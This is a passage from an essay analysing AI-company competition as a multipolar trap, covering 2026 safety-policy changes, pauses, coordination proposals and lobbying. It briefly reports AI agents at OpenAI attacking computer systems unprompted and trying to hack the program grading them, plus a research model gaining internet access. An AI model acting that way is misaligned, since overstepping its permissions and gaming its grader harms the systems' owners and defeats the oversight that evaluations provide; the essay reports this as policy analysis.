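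Safety can also win customers, and according to the "race to the top" argument, rivals then have to copy the safer company. Alexander made the same point about politicians and voters. In the two-company game at r = 5%, care would become the better choice only if customers cut the hasty company's chance of beating a careful one from 75% to about 55%. That seems possible for faults that customers notice, such as leaks of their data, but it is much less likely for rare and catastrophic behaviour, which customers cannot test for and which may never have appeared.

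A company's caution might still influence its rivals directly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. But in Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up depending on the size of the prize. In the main case, a small act of restraint doesn't change their pace, and a larger one slows them only partly.

José Luis Ricón, who wrote the Nintil reply to Alexander, objects that people are not purely selfish. He thinks a small change would be enough to escape most of these traps, perhaps treating people as 95% selfish instead of 100%. Companies here would need much more concern for their rivals than that. At r = 5%, a company would stop exploiting a careful competitor only if it gave the competitor's payoff about 61% of the weight of its own. But a little concern for the public could be enough. If the public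 lost 10,000 in a disaster, a company that gave this loss a weight of 5% would add 500 to its own loss of 100, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

But companies differ in how much they care, and in Polborn's model the least concerned competitor sets the level for all. A company with good intentions can also race harder if it believes the public would be safer with it in the lead. Ricón himself listed superintelligent machines as one of the few traps that looked hard to escape.

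His remedy for ordinary traps is a contract that binds nobody until everyone has signed, with a court to enforce it. In an assurance game, signing the contract might be enough if the companies could check on each other, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma they would also need the court.

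## How AI companies have acted under competition

A company might drop a safety promise because rivals are close behind, because keeping it costs too much, or because its staff have come to doubt the danger. Only pressure from rivals would make this a multipolar trap. The evidence for such pressure is good if the company names rivals as its reason or changes course after a rival acts, and if cost or doubt about the danger explains the change less well. A company's stated reason is not enough by itself, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that safety was expensive.

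### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI planned for competitive pressure in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains its rules for models that could cause severe harm, for instance through their knowledge of biology and chemistry. When it updated these rules in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism.

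The clause makes a company's safety standards depend on its rivals, but it only permits the company to loosen them, and the last condition limits how far. If every company had the same clause and kept to it, each could relax its standards only until it was slightly safer than the most careless company. They would all end up near that company's standard, much as in Polborn's model, but the clause would not let them undercut one another further.

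Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable AI, and the company had committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the change as "driven by a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

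Companies rarely name their rivals so directly. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for careless rivals in advance. In this it resembles the officials in Alexander's example, who protect a subsidy because of what they expect donors to do.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and said that one company could hardly achieve some safeguards alone. A RAND report had called the strictest level of security for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, "currently not possible". Williams and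 Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Cost and doubt therefore explain only part of why Anthropic dropped the pause. A company without rivals could wait until an impossible safeguard became possible. It would still have to pay salaries and satisfy investors, but it would not lose its place at the frontier. A company with rivals would fall behind during a long wait, and this is the reason Anthropic itself stressed.

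The change weakened safety less than the word "dropped" suggests. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and the old policy already had an escape clause. At first, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. The biggest change was in the starting point. Williams and Freund describe the old policy as beginning with strong safeguards and allowing weaker ones if rivals were careless, and the new policy as beginning with weaker safeguards and adding stronger ones if rivals are careful or Anthropic has a clear lead.

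In an assurance game, this difference can decide the outcome. Both policies favour care when rivals are known to be careful and allow less of it when rivals are known to be careless. They differ when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its rivals are, which it expects will often be the case. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety, delaying development if necessary, but only when it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. One secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from that promise, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases.

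Companies have also copied one another's precautions. Within months of Anthropic publishing the first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way this happens. When new employees joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible where researchers are scarce.

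Practices that slow a company down are harder to copy. Amodei concedes that although a leading company has the most influence over others, being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic then draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards a safety standard he considers far too low. Williams and Freund also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's promises will now copy its retreat.

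### Pauses and delays

Two frontier companies voluntarily slowed down in 2026, which they would not have done if slowing down meant elimination. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was taking a two-week pause from some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

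OpenAI had reasons to stop that had little to do with its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an earlier incident in which a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. A company whose own models have just done this has good reason to fear the next failure, for its own sake and the public's. Likewise, in the two-company game, care becomes the better choice once the danger to the company itself is high enough. OpenAI's September pause is good evidence that a company can stop after something goes wrong, but not that one would stop beforehand. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

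Anthropic's delay is a better test because no incident forced it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead.

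The delay probably improves safety much less than that. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the postponement, and so does most of the progress toward dangerous systems.

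Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training. Lifland estimates that this would slow progress more than the six-week delay if Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over AI research. Under that estimate, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait, during which researchers can use the only slightly worse previous model, postpones superintelligence by 37 days. Because these estimates share a model, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares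 the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

It is unclear whether these acts hurt the companies competitively. Anthropic could lose six weeks of sales from a better model even if its research lost only a few days. But investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's price is weak evidence, particularly because Amodei had also proposed a law that would slow his rivals. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and was moving its chips to a later stage, as it would have done anyway. The delayed run is not due to start until January, so any harm may not show for months.

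OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days, also short compared with a gap of a few months. The evidence so far fits a trap in which companies can withstand small slowdowns but have not tried large ones. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### Attempts to bind everyone

Large sacrifices would probably require an agreement, and during 2026 the companies and their staff repeatedly asked for one. In June, Anthropic proposed "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on treaties limiting nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said the leading companies would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah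 Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine.

In July, more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. As quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown. Their request suggests that the fifth premise, that no agreement binds the rivals, holds partly for technical reasons. Companies cannot hold one another to a limit they cannot check, and secrecy undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model for the same reason.

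In the first step of Amodei's September plan, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support.

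On September 18, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit doesn't show that a court would accept the claim, but it adds a risk to any private agreement, even one that would serve the public.

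American law lets candidates agree to limit campaign spending, as Brown and Warren did with the People's Pledge, but it bars legislatures from capping what candidates spend. Legislatures can regulate AI companies, but companies that agree to limits among themselves may have to defend the agreement in court.

This makes legislation the more obvious route for AI. In November, Amodei proposed a federal law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, which Lifland estimates would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. A national law can bind both Anthropic and OpenAI, but not a competitor abroad. Lifland supports much of the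 plan but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

David Sacks, who advises the White House, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term means regulation that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can bear the fixed costs of audits and evaluators more easily than small ones, and a slower race suits whoever is ahead. But the waiting period falls hardest on a company that has just built the best model, because that company has the most to gain from using it immediately. A rule can benefit the companies that proposed it and still relieve every company of the pressure to race. How much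 the plan did of each would depend on its details, especially whether it exempted small developers.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks told the companies they could slow down if they wished but should ask for nothing in return. He argued for disciplining them through product liability instead of a system of official approval. Liability addresses part of the problem, since it makes a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the public. It works less well for a disaster too large for the company to pay for, or one that left no courts to order payment. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

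The Next Web reported that on the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without improving its predictions of text.

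Outside groups found a similar way around the People's Pledge. But Kaplan did not reject the idea of limits. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. The two companies disagree about what to measure, which is easier to resolve than a disagreement about whether to hold back at all.

By the end of 2026 the fifth premise still held at the federal level, but it looked less secure than in campaign finance. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled, but that Democrats, whose leaders wanted a bill, would take control of both houses of Congress in January. The White House might still resist a bill.

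### Where the two contests meet

Lawmakers who could regulate AI companies need campaign money, and people in the AI industry supply some of it. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

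Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. One primary is not enough to measure how many votes such spending changes, since candidates also differ in their records, supporters and opponents. As with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, the larger effect may be on politicians elsewhere who are deciding whether regulating the industry is worth the opposition it would attract.

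Lawmakers deciding on AI face donors on both sides, unlike the officials Alexander describes, whose donors all want the subsidy kept. One of the AI donors is a company asking for rules that would bind itself. This split may leave lawmakers freer to choose, because a candidate who loses one side's support can hope for the other's. But it also gives each side a reason to spend more when the other does, and a lawmaker who takes money from either side will depend on an AI donor while deciding how to regulate AI.
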